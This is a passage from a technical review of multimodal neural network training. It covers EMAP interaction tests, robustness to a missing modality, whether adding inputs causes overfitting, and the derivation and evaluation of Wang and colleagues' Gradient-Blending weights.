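Wu and colleagues also tried a training method that favours whichever branch the network is learning from more slowly. It raised accuracy to 91.4% on ModelNet40 and 91.0% on the digits, but only to 80.2% on gestures, a gain smaller than the variation between runs. Heavier L1 regularisation, a penalty on large weights often used against overfitting, made the ModelNet40 networks more lopsided.

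The rate describes the branches, so it does not show how much the network's averaged answer would change without an input. It also requires a network with this design. Even a network that strongly favours one input may not have lost any useful information. When Wu and colleagues supplied two copies of the same input, the differences between the two rates were spread symmetrically around zero, so a given network could favour either copy. Zhang and colleagues proved an extreme version of this for late-fusion networks without nonlinear layers. They showed that if one input fully determines the other, the network learns to use only one of them.

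### Removing only the interactions

Some tasks need a model to combine its inputs and not just add up evidence from each. A cheerful caption on a picture of a car crash may be sarcastic, though neither part is sarcastic alone. Hessel and Lee's EMAP (empirical multimodally-additive projection) finds out whether a trained model gains accuracy from such interactions. It replaces the model's scores with the closest ones that are a text score plus an image score:

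EMAP score = average for this text over all images + average for this image over all texts − average over all pairs

Hessel and Lee give a small example with three pairs, where a positive score means "yes".

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text 1 | −1.3 | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| Text 2 | 0.8 | 3.0 | 1.1 |
| Text 3 | 1.1 | −0.1 | 0.7 |

The real pairs lie on the diagonal. The row for text 1 averages −0.4, the column for image 1 averages 0.2, and the whole table averages 0.6. The first pair's score therefore changes from −1.3 to −0.4 + 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.8. The scores for the other two pairs change from 3.0 to 2.1 and from 0.7 to 0.5. No score changes sign, so every prediction stays the same and the interactions made no difference to accuracy.

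On an artificial task that depends entirely on interaction, EMAP lowered a neural network's accuracy from 99.0% to 53.8%, close to chance. On VQA v2, it lowered the accuracy of LXMERT, a pretrained transformer, from 70.3% to 40.5%. Hessel and Lee also tested models on seven tasks involving social media posts, such as judging the sentiment of a tweet with a picture. EMAP changed the best model's score by 0.4 points or less on six of these tasks and lowered it by 2.4 points on the seventh.

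On one of the sentiment tasks, a model capable of using interactions scored 80.9% and a linear model scored 76.1%. The first model's EMAP scored 80.7%, so nearly all of its gain over the linear model must have come from something other than interactions.

EMAP does not test claim (c). The late-fusion network in the first section adds its video and audio scores, so EMAP does not change its predictions, however much the network uses each input. EMAP can even miss rules that need both inputs. If the text and image each have one yes/no feature, an additive model with a threshold can fit 14 of the 16 possible rules, including "both must be yes" but not "exactly one must be yes" or its opposite. EMAP also takes a lot of computation, since 500 test examples require 250,000 evaluations.

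### Testing the tests

Researchers can check a measure on a model whose behaviour they already know. In *Which Modality Decides?*, Hasić, Wang and colleagues (2026) paired pictures of digits with text records that contained an unrelated number. They trained one classifier to report the digit in the picture and another to report the number in the text, then used several measures to assess which input mattered more for each of 100 examples.

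MM-SHAP, which adds up Shapley values for individual words and image patches, was right on 97% of examples with the text classifier but only 28% with the picture classifier. Input×Gradient, which multiplies each input value by the output's sensitivity to it, was right on 94% of examples with the picture classifier but only 12% with the text classifier. InterSHAP, which separates out interactions, was right every time, as was the method that Hasić and colleagues propose. They did not test the perceptual score or EMAP. Real classifiers rarely depend so heavily on one input, but a measure that fails in this simple case is hard to trust in a harder one.

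### When the input a model relies on goes missing

A model that relies heavily on one input performs worse when that input is missing, as when a microphone fails or a user leaves a caption blank. In *Are Multimodal Transformers Robust to Missing Modality?*, Ma, Ren and colleagues (2022) trained ViLT, a transformer that processes words and image patches together, on complete image-text pairs. They then removed the text from 70% of the test examples.

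| Dataset | Measure | All text present | 30% of text present | Image-only model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MM-IMDb (film genres) | F1 | 55.3 | 31.2 | 35.0 |
| Food-101 (dishes) | accuracy | 91.9 | 65.9 | 71.5 |
| Hateful Memes | AUROC × 100 | 70.2 | 60.2 | 56.3 |

F1 combines the share of a model's positive predictions that are correct with the share of true cases that it finds. On the first two datasets, the joint model did worse with text for 30% of the examples than a model that had never seen any text. If it kept its usual accuracy of 91.9% on the complete Food-101 examples, it must have been right on only about 55% of those without text, some 17 points below the image-only model. Its accuracy of 58.4% when 10% of the examples had text implies the same figure. So besides losing the information in the text, the joint model made worse use of the pictures than a model trained on pictures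 alone.

Hateful Memes was the exception, perhaps because neither input is very useful alone on that dataset. Ma and colleagues also found that the best point to fuse the inputs depended on the dataset. With 30% of the text, late fusion did better on Food-101 (69.1 vs. 65.9), early fusion did better on Hateful Memes (60.2 vs. 57.8), and the two nearly tied on MM-IMDb.

*Do More Modalities Always Help?* (Sui, Tan and colleagues, 2026), a larger follow-up with newer models, found a similar result. It tested nine designs on three datasets, this time removing every image and keeping the text. In 26 of the 27 combinations of design and dataset, the joint model with both inputs did best, a text-only model came second, and the joint model without its images came last. Removing the images lowered the joint model's F1 score by an average of 4.7 points, with a range from 0.08 to 20.3. The drop tended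 to be larger for designs in which the modalities interact more, such as cross-attention.

Part of this loss may occur because the joint models had never received a blank in place of the image before the test, not because they rely on the image. The text-only models were trained with that blank. On SNLI-VE, where a model judges whether a sentence follows from a picture, Sui and colleagues found the largest loss, 20.3 points, in the cross-attention network. Training it both with and without images recovered 13.6 points of F1 on the image-free test and lowered its score on complete examples by 0.9 points.

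Sound can be the input that a model depends on most. In *Robust Multimodal Learning via Cross-Modal Proxy Tokens* (2025), nearly all the existing methods lost a lot of accuracy without audio on CREMA-D and on Kinetics-Sound, a selection of Kinetics actions that people can both see and hear. Methods designed for missing inputs do not always help. Rheude and colleagues found that three of them did not reliably beat a simple late-fusion network on hospital data.

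## Is the larger network simply overfitting?

The measures above can show that a network makes little use of an input, but not what went wrong in training. Wang and colleagues first offered the network's size as an explanation. Their late-fusion network for frames and sound had nearly twice as many parameters (adjustable weights) as the RGB network, because it needed a second encoder. A network with more parameters can usually fit its training examples more closely, including their accidental patterns. If size fully explains the problem, a second modality hurts because it adds an encoder, and it hardly matters which modality it is.

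### Better on the training videos, worse on new ones

The supplement to the 2020 paper gives top-1 accuracy on the training videos as well as the validation videos.

| Dataset | Input | Training | Validation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinetics | RGB | 90.0 | 72.6 | 17.4 |
| Kinetics | flow | 75.1 | 62.1 | 13.0 |
| Kinetics | audio | 85.9 | 19.7 | 66.2 |
| Kinetics | RGB + audio | 95.6 | 71.4 | 24.2 |
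| Kinetics | RGB + flow | 91.9 | 71.3 | 20.6 |
| Kinetics | flow + audio | 83.2 | 58.3 | 24.9 |
| Kinetics | RGB + flow + audio | 96.5 | 70.0 | 26.5 |
| Mini-Sports | RGB | 77.6 | 62.7 | 14.9 |
| Mini-Sports | audio | 56.1 | 22.1 | 34.0 |
| Mini-Sports | RGB + audio | 84.2 | 60.2 | 24.0 |

On Kinetics, adding sound to RGB reduced training error from 10.0% to 4.4% but raised validation error from 27.4% to 28.6%. This is overfitting by the usual definition, and the same pattern appears on Mini-Sports.

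The table is weaker evidence that the number of parameters is to blame. The audio-only network has by far the largest gap, with 86% accuracy on the training videos and 20% on new ones, yet it can't be bigger than the RGB network, since the two together are less than twice the RGB network's size. The audio-only network seems to have learned to recognise particular recordings much more than the sounds of particular actions.

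The flow results support the same conclusion. The flow encoder has the same design as the RGB encoder, so adding it also roughly doubles the network, but training errors fell only from 10.0% to 8.1%. How much a second encoder memorises evidently depends on its input. The extra memorising also doesn't predict the drop in validation accuracy very well, because the drop was almost the same for flow and sound.

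The flow and audio network doesn't look like a simple case of overfitting. It scored 83.2% on the training videos, below the 85.9% for audio alone, although it could have matched the audio model by copying it. Wang and colleagues call the two figures similar, and a small mismatch is possible because training minimises loss, not accuracy. Still, excess capacity should make a network fit its training data better.

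Size alone would also predict a drop on mini-AudioSet, where the same kind of network gained 7.4 points over audio alone.

### Do the usual cures for overfitting work?

Wang and colleagues tried several on Kinetics with RGB and audio.

| Network | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|
| RGB alone | 72.6 |
| Late fusion, no remedy | 71.4 |
| Late fusion, early stopping | 71.3 |
| Late fusion, pre-trained encoders | 71.7 |
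| Late fusion, dropout | 72.9 |
| Intermediate fusion by concatenation | 72.8 |
| Squeeze-and-excitation gate | 71.4 |
| Non-local gate | 72.0 |

Dropout blanks a random part of the fused features at each training step so that the network cannot depend on any one of them. It improved late fusion by 1.5 points. Intermediate fusion, which joins the two streams after the third of the encoders' five blocks, scored 1.4 points higher than late fusion. It has 37% fewer parameters than late fusion but is still roughly a quarter larger than the RGB network. Wang and colleagues take these gains as confirmation that the late-fusion network was overfitting.

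On Kinetics, dropout and intermediate fusion each removed the drop in accuracy, but neither network gained much from the soundtrack. Their leads over RGB alone were 0.2 or 0.3 points, or 40 to 60 videos out of 20,000, which could easily be chance. On mini-Sports, dropout recovered only about half of the loss, reaching 61.4% against 60.2% without it and 62.7% for RGB alone. Intermediate fusion is also an imperfect test of the effect of network size, because it changes where the modalities are combined as well as the number of parameters.

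The two gates let one stream adjust the other. The squeeze-and-excitation gate averages one stream's features and uses the result to scale each channel of the other stream. The non-local gate uses attention to let each part of the picture draw on the most relevant parts of the combined sound and picture features. Neither gate beat RGB alone. Low-rank fusion, another way of combining the features, reached 69.3%, which was worse than concatenation.

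Wang and colleagues tested early stopping, which should help a network that learns useful patterns and then starts memorising. They ran 25%, 50% and 75% of the usual training steps in each epoch (normally one pass through the training data). The shorter schedules reduced overfitting but left the network undertrained, and even the best of them, 75%, did worse than full training. Wang and colleagues say the RGB stream in particular tended to underfit. The network may have begun memorising soundtracks before it had finished learning from the frames, in which case no single stopping point would suit both. However, they shortened training by a fixed fraction, while the more common practice is to stop when validation accuracy peaks.

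The pre-training result is harder to explain by a simple lack of good features. Each encoder was first trained alone, and the joined network then continued training from those weights, but it still finished 0.9 points below RGB alone.

Gradient-Blending, their own remedy, is the clearest evidence that a network of this size can do well. It keeps both encoders and adds a classifier for each modality. The simpler version reached 74.7% accuracy and the full version 75.8%. So the extra parameters don't prevent a network from beating the RGB-only model, although they may make naive training more likely to go wrong.

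### Separating the parameters from the input

Adding sound to a video network makes the network bigger and gives it another input that it can use to memorise the training data. Wang and colleagues varied the network's size while keeping both inputs, by fusing earlier and by using more or fewer fusion layers. But they report no experiment that adds a second encoder without adding a second modality, which wouldn't be hard to design.

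The most direct control is a late-fusion network with two RGB encoders, trained in the same way as the network with RGB and audio. It has the extra capacity but no new input. If its accuracy also fell below that of a single RGB encoder, size would be the likely cause. If it matched or beat the single encoder, the more likely cause would be the audio, or the combination of unlike inputs. Another control would match total size by widening the RGB network or narrowing the two encoders in the joint one. A third would give each training video a fixed soundtrack from an unrelated video. The network could use this soundtrack to memorise the training videos but could learn nothing general from it, so any further loss of accuracy compared with the two-RGB network would come from memorising.

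Several later studies come near one of these controls, though none of them set out to explain the 2020 drop.

*Attend-Fusion* (2024) compares video classifiers with and without sound. A late-fusion network with 341 million parameters scored 80.9 on global average precision, a ranking measure out of 100, while its picture-only version, with 110 million, scored 76.3. A fusion network with 72 million parameters, fewer than the picture-only one, scored 80.6. The two fusion networks differed nearly fivefold in size but by only 0.3 points in score. Neither scored below the picture-only network, so the comparison doesn't show why adding an input sometimes lowers accuracy.

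*On the Benefits of Early Fusion in Multimodal Representation Learning* (2020) created picture-only and sound-only versions of its network by setting the other input to zero, which left the architecture unchanged. This was meant to check that the network could learn from either input, and it could, though not equally well from both. Setting an input to zero is a fairer control for early fusion, where the later layers process whichever input is present, than for late fusion, where an encoder that only receives zeros has nothing to memorise.

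Model size seems to matter more when data are scarce. *A Shared Encoder Approach to Multimodal Representation Learning* (2025) trained models to match images with texts, using either a separate encoder for each or one encoder for both. The best shared design beat the standard separate encoders on seven of eight tasks, and beat a model with 70% more parameters on five of eight. The advantage of sharing grew as the training set shrank. This fits the capacity explanation, but matching an image to a text has no unimodal baseline, and sharing an encoder may help for reasons other than its smaller size.

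A unimodal ensemble has about as many parameters as a late-fusion network, but it trains each encoder separately, with its own classifier, and then combines their predictions. Du and colleagues proved, for a simplified model of data, that the ensemble can beat joint training with high probability, because joint training learns fewer features from each modality. Joint training wins under other conditions. Parameter count can't explain either result because the two models are so close in size.

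Adding a modality does not always increase memorisation. *MultiMem* (2026) measured memorisation in contrastive models, which learn to match the image, text and sound that belong to the same item. Training on all three pairings of modalities reduced memorisation and improved performance on new data. This result may not carry over to classifiers, which can memorise more easily by linking an accidental feature of one soundtrack directly to a label.

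### How much data would make the second input worthwhile?

Learning theory makes the capacity explanation more precise. *What Makes Multi-modal Learning Better than Single (Provably)* (Huang, Du et al., 2021) considers a model that first encodes its inputs and then classifies the result. It defines the quality of the encoding as how far the loss on new data would stay above the lowest achievable even with the best possible classifier, so lower values are better. Its first theorem shows that, with enough data, the difference in error between two models with different sets of modalities depends mainly on the difference in this quality.

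Their second theorem puts an upper limit on how bad the encoding can be. The limit is a sum of the training loss and several terms that shrink as the number of training examples, m, grows. Some of those terms depend on C, a measure of how complex the set of available functions is. They use Rademacher complexity, which is roughly how well the functions can fit random labels. Comparing the limits for two sets of modalities gives a rule: use the larger set if

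training loss with fewer − training loss with more ≥ √(C_more / m) − √(C_fewer / m)

Suppose, with invented figures, that C is 400 with the extra modality and 100 without it. With 10,000 examples, the right-hand side is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. With a million examples, it is 0.02 − 0.01 = 0.01. If the extra modality lowers the training loss by 0.05, then under the rule it is worth adding with a million examples but not with 10,000.

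The rule compares upper limits on error, not actual errors, so a model can satisfy it and still do worse. Huang and colleagues proved that an extra modality never harms the encoding in the special case where everything is linear, but they left the general question open. The complexity term C is also not a parameter count. Huang and colleagues point to work suggesting that, by a better measure, complexity may hardly change or may even fall as networks grow, in which case the rule always favours more modalities.

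More importantly, the theory assumes that training finds the best available fit. Huang and colleagues say that explaining the performance drop would require analyzing training itself. The assumption may fail for the flow and audio network on Kinetics, which fitted its training videos less well than an audio-only network did.

They also tested the role of sample size on IEMOCAP, a dataset of acted conversations with six emotion labels and 13,200 training examples. With all the data, text alone scored 49.9%, text with one other modality scored 51.1% or 53.0% (their tables disagree about which was audio and which was video), and all three modalities scored 53.9%. They write that the three-modality model did worse than the unimodal one when data were scarce. Their own table doesn't show this:

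| Share of training data | Text | All three modalities |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 29.1 | 32.2 |
| 1% | 45.6 | 46.4 |
| 10% | 48.3 | 50.8 |
| 100% | 49.9 | 53.9 |

The three-modality model beat the text-only model at every training set size. With 1% of the data or less, it lost to the better of the two-modality models, and one pair scored 38.4% with 0.1% of the data. However, 0.1% is about 13 examples, and scores varied by several points from run to run, so the experiment supports the predicted trade-off only weakly.

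*Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws* (2026) provides cleaner evidence. In its experiments on digits, the training data mixed examples that had one modality with examples that had both. On tasks where only one modality mattered, a model trained on few paired examples had a higher test loss when given both modalities than when given only the relevant one. The difference disappeared after about 8,000 pairs. The paper's explanation is that the model needs paired examples to learn that the other input is irrelevant. The harm therefore depended on the amount of paired data, but part of it came from testing on a kind of example that was rare in training, which is not the situation in Kinetics.

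A second modality can also reduce the amount of data a model needs. *A Theory of Multimodal Learning* (2023) proves error bounds that are up to about √n times tighter than typical unimodal ones, where n is the number of training examples. This advantage requires modalities that are related but different. A multimodal model can learn separately how the modalities relate to each other and how they together determine the answer, while a unimodal model has to learn both in one step.

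If lack of data caused the drop on Kinetics, the drop should shrink as the training set grows. Wang and colleagues ran their weighting procedure on 25%, 50% and 75% of Kinetics to check whether the weights stayed the same, which they roughly did, but did not report how the drop changed.

### Too much fitting, or too little?

A large gap between training and validation accuracy can also arise when a network learns too little from one of its inputs. In their 2022 paper on modality competition, Huang and colleagues proved that, for their simplified data, joint training reaches zero training error, but its test error is roughly a weighted average of the unimodal models' errors. An average can't be lower than its smallest term, so the joint network can't do appreciably better than the best unimodal model, and usually does worse. In their proof, this happens because each encoder learns less than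 it could. Wu and colleagues trained every network in their gesture and object experiments on greedy learning until it got all its training examples right, and the networks still relied unevenly on their inputs.

The joint network trained on VGGSound in 2021 got nearly all its training clips right, but its video encoder fitted those clips far less closely than one trained alone. Wei, Luo and Luo (2025) report in *Boosting Multimodal Learning via Disentangled Gradient Learning* that even the dominant modality does worse in a multimodal model than when trained alone, and describe multimodal models as under-optimised. Capacity does not easily explain these results, because adding an encoder takes no parameters away from the existing one.

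### Two citations for the capacity explanation

Chaudhuri and colleagues write that two later papers supported the idea that greater capacity causes overfitting. One of them, *Multimodal Patient Representation Learning with Missing Modalities and Labels* (Wu, Dadu and colleagues, 2024), introduces MUSE, a method for patients whose records lack some inputs or outcomes. The paper mentions modality collapse, citing the 2022 work on variational autoencoders, and compares MUSE with other multimodal methods. It does not test the effect of capacity, since its results include no unimodal model and no experiment that varies a network's size.

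The paper comes closest to addressing the question in a remark that HGMF, one of the competing methods, has a complicated design that is hard to train and liable to overfit. HGMF scored an AUROC of 0.871 at predicting deaths from hospital records, while two simpler methods scored 0.884 and 0.890. It fell somewhat further behind on a smaller Alzheimer's dataset, scoring 0.885 against 0.903 and 0.910. These results are consistent with overfitting, but they only compare multimodal designs with each other, and the designs differ in more than size.

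The other citation is to a 2023 conference paper by Zhou and colleagues on a curriculum for multimodal learning. A curriculum changes what a network trains on and when, but not how many parameters it has, so even a large improvement from one would be evidence about the training and would not test the effect of the network's size.

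## Do different modalities generalise at different rates?

The second explanation that Wang and colleagues proposed in 2020 is that each modality overfits and generalises at its own rate, so a single training schedule can't suit every encoder in a joint network. On Kinetics, for example, the audio-only network memorised its training videos much more than the RGB network did.

Suppose a network is learning to tell drumming, mowing and swimming apart. Its audio encoder learns everything useful about the soundtracks in five epochs, but its video encoder needs forty. Stopping after five epochs leaves the video encoder undertrained, while continuing to forty gives the audio encoder thirty-five epochs to memorise camera hum and other incidental details of the training clips. These memorised features predict the training labels well, so the classifier gives them large weights, but on a new clip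 they add mostly noise to the scores.

The early-stopping results fit this account, because the shorter schedules reduced overfitting but left the RGB stream undertrained.

### Measuring overfitting and generalisation

Wang and colleagues turned the idea into a number, using two quantities that anyone can read off a learning curve:

O (overfitting) = validation loss − training loss

G (generalisation) = fall in validation loss since training began

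The overfitting-to-generalisation ratio, or OGR, compares how much each has grown between two points in training:

OGR = | growth in O / growth in G |

Here are some invented losses for one network.

| Epoch | Training loss | Validation loss | O |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |
| 20 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 30 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 1.0 |

Between epochs 10 and 20, O grows by 0.4 and the validation loss falls by 0.5, so the OGR is 0.8. Between epochs 20 and 30, O grows by 0.5 and the validation loss falls by only 0.1, so the OGR is 5. Most of what the network learns in the second period applies only to the training clips.

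The ratio stops making sense once the validation loss starts to rise. If the loss rose by 0.5 over the next ten epochs while O grew by 1.0, the OGR would be 2, which looks better than 5 even though the network is getting worse.

Choosing the training procedure with the lowest OGR over the whole run has two problems. It would take a lot of compute, because it means searching over entire training runs. More basically, a network that has hardly learned anything gets an excellent score. For example, a classifier that guesses at random among 400 actions has a loss of about 6.0. If a little training lowers the training loss to 5.90 and the validation loss to 5.91, then O is 0.01, G is 0.09 and the OGR is 0.11. Few good networks could match that ratio, even though this one is nearly useless.

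Wang and colleagues therefore minimise the ratio one training step at a time. Each step must update the network, so they can choose only the direction of the update.

### The best mix of losses

To have several directions to choose from, they attach a separate classifier to each encoder and keep the joint classifier as well. A network with RGB and audio then has three losses, and each loss has its own gradient. The gradient of the RGB loss is zero for every weight in the audio encoder, and the reverse holds for the audio loss. Gradient-Blending trains the network on a weighted sum of all three:

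total loss = w₁ × RGB loss + w₂ × audio loss + w₃ × joint loss

The question is which weights give the lowest OGR. Let g be the gradient of the training loss and g* the gradient of the true loss, meaning the average loss on all the clips the network might meet. A small step along some direction v lowers the training loss in proportion to ⟨g, v⟩, the sum of the products of matching entries in g and v. It lowers the true loss in proportion to ⟨g*, v⟩. For that step,

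G = ⟨g*, v⟩ and O = ⟨g − g*, v⟩

Both quantities simply add up when we mix directions. If the three losses have generalisation G₁, G₂, G₃ and overfitting O₁, O₂, O₃, the mixture has

G = w₁G₁ + w₂G₂ + w₃G₃ and O = w₁O₁ + w₂O₂ + w₃O₃

The aim is to make the average of (O/G)² as small as possible. Doubling all the weights doubles both O and G and leaves the ratio alone, so we can fix G at 1 and minimise the average of O². Multiplying out the square gives terms such as w₁²O₁² and cross terms such as 2w₁w₂O₁O₂. Wang and colleagues assume that the cross terms average to zero, which means that the losses' overfitting is uncorrelated. What remains is

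w₁²σ₁² + w₂²σ₂² + w₃²σ₃²

where σ₁² is the average of O₁², and so on. At the minimum, moving a little weight from one loss to another can't help, so the extra overfitting per unit of extra generalisation must be the same for every loss. For loss k, that quantity is 2wₖσₖ²/Gₖ. Setting it equal to the same constant for all of them gives the result:

wₖ is proportional to Gₖ / σₖ², or in practice Gₖ / Oₖ²

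The derivation settles only the proportions. Multiplying every weight by two would double the size of each step, just as doubling the learning rate does, so it is sensible to divide the weights by their total and make them sum to one. (The scaling constant printed in the paper has a stray factor of two, and the weights it gives sum to two.)

The following figures are illustrative.

| Loss | G | O | G/O² | Weight |
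|---|---|---|---|---|
| RGB | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.00 | 0.61 |
| Audio | 0.5 | 3.0 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Joint | 2.1 | 1.3 | 1.24 | 0.38 |

The weights add up to 1.01 because of rounding. The audio loss gets almost no weight because it overfits three times as much as the RGB loss and the formula squares the overfitting. The joint loss generalises slightly better than the RGB loss but gets less weight because it overfits more. If the overfitting is uncorrelated across the losses, the mixture has an OGR of 0.39, compared with 0.50 for the RGB loss alone.

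These weights are close to the published ones for RGB and audio on Kinetics, which are 0.63, 0.01 and 0.36. The training and validation accuracies in the previous section roughly reproduce most of the published weights. Wang and colleagues found that accuracy works as well as loss for this purpose, so we can use validation accuracy as G and the gap between training and validation accuracy as O.

| Dataset | Losses, in order | Weights from accuracies | Published weights |
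|---|---|---|---|
| Kinetics | RGB, audio, joint | 0.65, 0.01, 0.33 | 0.63, 0.01, 0.36 |
| Kinetics | RGB, flow, joint | 0.31, 0.47, 0.22 | 0.31, 0.50, 0.20 |
| Kinetics | flow, audio, joint | 0.79, 0.01, 0.20 | 0.83, 0.01, 0.16 |
| Mini-Sports | RGB, audio, joint | 0.70, 0.05, 0.26 | 0.65, 0.06, 0.29 |

Flow gets more weight than RGB, even though it is about ten points less accurate, because its gap is smaller (13.0 points versus 17.4).

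If the overfitting of two losses is correlated, the cross terms no longer vanish. The formula for the best weights then multiplies the inverse of the matrix of average products OₖOⱼ by the vector of G values. For two losses with the same G and σ², an equal mixture halves the squared OGR if their overfitting is uncorrelated and leaves it unchanged if their overfitting is perfectly correlated. With unequal losses, a strong correlation can make one weight negative, so training would increase that loss.

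Wang and colleagues write that the cross terms were often small in informal experiments, and suggest this is because the modalities carry complementary information. That is plausible for RGB and audio, but less obvious for RGB and the joint loss, since both train the same RGB encoder on the same clips.

### Offline and online versions

The offline version computes the weights once:

1. Train a separate network on each modality, and a naive joint network, for the full number of epochs.
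2. Measure O and G for each network, using clips held out from the training set.
3. Compute the weights from G/O².
4. Train a new network with all the classifiers, keeping those weights fixed.

With two modalities, Gradient-Blending needs three training runs to estimate the weights before the final run. Wang and colleagues held out 8% of the training videos for Kinetics and mini-Sports and 13% for mini-AudioSet, and noted that estimating the weights on a fraction of the data reduces the computation. The extra computation is still a common complaint. *On-the-fly Modulation for Balanced Multimodal Learning* (2024) found that Gradient-Blending was the most accurate of the methods it compared on Kinetics-Sounds, but took considerably longer to train than the method it proposed.

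The online version recomputes the weights for each stretch of training. The first stretch lasts ten epochs and later ones last five. At the start of each stretch, it makes a copy of the current network for each loss, trains the copies to the end of the stretch, and measures O and G over that period. The main network then trains through the same stretch with the resulting weights.

On Kinetics, the online weights slightly favoured RGB at first, concentrated on the RGB encoder at epoch 15, and shifted almost entirely to the joint loss at epoch 20. They then stabilised with a strong emphasis on RGB. This supports the idea that the right weighting depends on the stage of training, though the evidence comes from one pair of modalities on one dataset.

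The derivation is about single steps, but the offline version uses O and G from a whole run. This brings back, in a different form, the problem with networks that have learned very little. Suppose one modality is nearly impossible to learn from, and its network ends up with G = 0.2 and O = 0.1. Its G/O² is 20, ten times that of the RGB loss in the example above, so the formula would give most of the weight to the modality whose network learned least.

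Wei, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Diagnosing and Re-learning for Balanced Multimodal Learning*, added random noise to the soundtracks of CREMA-D's emotional speech clips. Gradient-Blending then scored 61.2%, below the naive joint network's 65.9%. In theory, Gradient-Blending should give a useless modality's loss no weight. Wei and colleagues suggest that noisy audio leads to poor features on both training and validation clips, and so to a small gap between them. If so, that small gap, O, could have given the noisy audio a large weight, but this is a guess.

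*Moving Beyond More Views* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2026), a later adaptation, has the same weakness in a stronger form. It combines first-person and third-person videos to judge how skilled someone is at a task, but leaves out G and weights each stream only by how little it overfits. A stream from which the network learned nothing would therefore get the largest weight.

### What Gradient-Blending achieved

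The 2020 paper compares the offline version with a network trained on the same three losses with equal weights, which separates the effect of adding losses from the effect of choosing their weights. Scores are top-1 accuracy, except for mini-AudioSet, which uses mean average precision.

| Dataset | Best single input | Naive joint | Equal loss weights | Gradient-Blending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinetics | 72.6 | 71.7 | 70.8 | 74.7 |
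| Mini-Sports | 62.7 | 60.2 | 62.1 | 62.8 |
| Mini-AudioSet | 29.1 | 36.5 | 37.7 | 37.8 |

The online version of Gradient-Blending reached 75.8 on Kinetics, 3.2 points above RGB alone. On mini-Sports, Gradient-Blending removed the performance drop but gained only 0.1 points over RGB, or about 20 videos out of 20,000, so the soundtrack barely helped. On mini-AudioSet it performed about the same as equal weights, which is unsurprising because its own weights there were not far from equal (0.38, 0.24 and 0.38).

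It also helped with other inputs, optimisers and kinds of fusion on Kinetics.

| Kinetics network | Best single input | Naive joint | Gradient-Blending |
|---|---|---|---|
| RGB + flow | 72.6 | 71.3 | 73.1 |
| Flow + audio | 62.1 | 58.3 | 66.3 |
| RGB + flow + audio | 72.6 | 70.0 | 74.9 |
| RGB + audio, Adam | 69.3 | 66.4 | 72.1 |
| RGB + audio, AdaGrad | 68.9 | 65.2 | 71.3 |
| RGB + audio, intermediate fusion | 72.6 | 72.8 | 73.6 |
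| RGB + audio, low-rank fusion | 72.6 | 69.3 | 73.5 |

Combining RGB and flow improves on the best single input by only 0.5 points, while combining flow and audio gives the largest gain. Using all three inputs is only 0.2 points better than using RGB and audio, and that difference is about the size of the variation between runs.

Gradient-Blending also helped bigger networks. With a 152-layer RGB encoder, it raised Kinetics accuracy from 77.8% for RGB alone to 79.1%. When the researchers first pretrained that encoder on a huge collection of other videos, Gradient-Blending raised accuracy from 82.5% to 83.3%. On EPIC-Kitchens, it beat RGB alone on verbs (59.2% to 56.6%) and actions (25.6% to 24.9%) but fell slightly short on nouns (36.1% to 36.4%).

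In another test, Wang and colleagues took snapshots of the online network at eight points in training. From each one, they trained one copy with the blended losses and another with the joint loss alone until the end of the next stretch. They then froze the encoders and retrained the classifiers to compare what the encoders had learned. The blended copy performed better every time. This shows that the blended weights beat a single joint loss, but not that they are the best weights, so the paper's description of the result as empirical proof of its formula is too strong.

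### Does the success of the method confirm the explanation?

Gradient-Blending is based on the theory that modalities generalise at different rates, and it works. Its success doesn't show that the theory correctly explains why naive training fails, because the method could work for other reasons.

With the Kinetics weights, the audio encoder's own loss has a weight of about 0.01, so nearly all of its training signal still comes from the joint loss, which is now multiplied by 0.36. With plain gradient descent, this is roughly the same as cutting the audio encoder's learning rate to a third. The RGB encoder also gets a weaker signal from the joint loss, but its own loss has a weight of 0.63. Slowing the audio encoder fits the theory that audio overfits too fast. Training the RGB encoder directly might help even if that theory were wrong, for instance because an RGB encoder in a joint network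 gets too little signal to learn properly.

The results with Adam and AdaGrad suggest that the direct training matters more than slowing the audio. Both optimisers adjust each weight's step size according to the size of its past gradients, so the audio encoder learns about as fast as before even if all its gradients shrink to a third of their size. Yet Gradient-Blending gained 5.7 points over naive training with Adam and 6.1 with AdaGrad, compared with 3.0 with plain gradient descent. If the blending weights were similar in those runs, slowing the audio can't explain much of the gain.

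Texting was one of the actions on which Gradient-Blending improved most over RGB alone, although an audio-only network classified almost no texting videos correctly. Wang and colleagues present the gain as a benefit of combining the two inputs, but the extra loss might have produced a better RGB encoder, or the sound might help only in combination with the picture.

Some evidence favours their explanation. On Kinetics, equal weights reached 70.8%, which was worse than naive training, so adding losses isn't enough by itself. Equal weights train the audio encoder hard on its own loss, which, according to the theory, is harmful for a modality that overfits so badly. On mini-Sports, where audio's gap was about half as large, equal weights recovered 1.9 of the 2.6 points that Gradient-Blending gained, and on mini-AudioSet they recovered 1.2 of 1.3. The choice of weights seems to matter most where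 one modality overfits far more than the other.

Held-out data also appears important for choosing the weights. When Wang and colleagues let the network learn the weights along with its other parameters, the result was similar to that of naive joint training. The learned weights favoured the joint loss, which was lowest on the training set.

Wei and Hu (2024), in *MMPareto*, ran the same comparison on Kinetics-Sounds. They used a smaller network that they trained from scratch.

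| Training | Accuracy on Kinetics-Sounds |
|---|---|
| Audio alone | 53.6 |
| Video alone | 49.2 |
| Joint loss only | 64.6 |
| Joint and unimodal losses, equal weights | 68.3 |
| Gradient-Blending | 68.9 |

Adding the losses with equal weights accounted for 3.7 of the 4.3 points gained, and the OGR weights for only 0.6. The proportions were similar on CREMA-D. With a transformer, the OGR weights contributed more when Wei and Hu trained from scratch (44.7%, against 43.3% with equal weights) but nothing when they started from a pretrained model (69.4% for both).

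These results are compatible with the ones on Kinetics. Audio alone beat video alone on Kinetics-Sounds, so there may be less reason to treat the two losses differently there. But the results show that most of a method's success can come from the unimodal losses. Wei and colleagues found the same with a quite different method, which periodically moves each encoder's weights part of the way back to their starting values. Adding unimodal losses raised its accuracy on Kinetics-Sounds from 69.1% to 72.2%.

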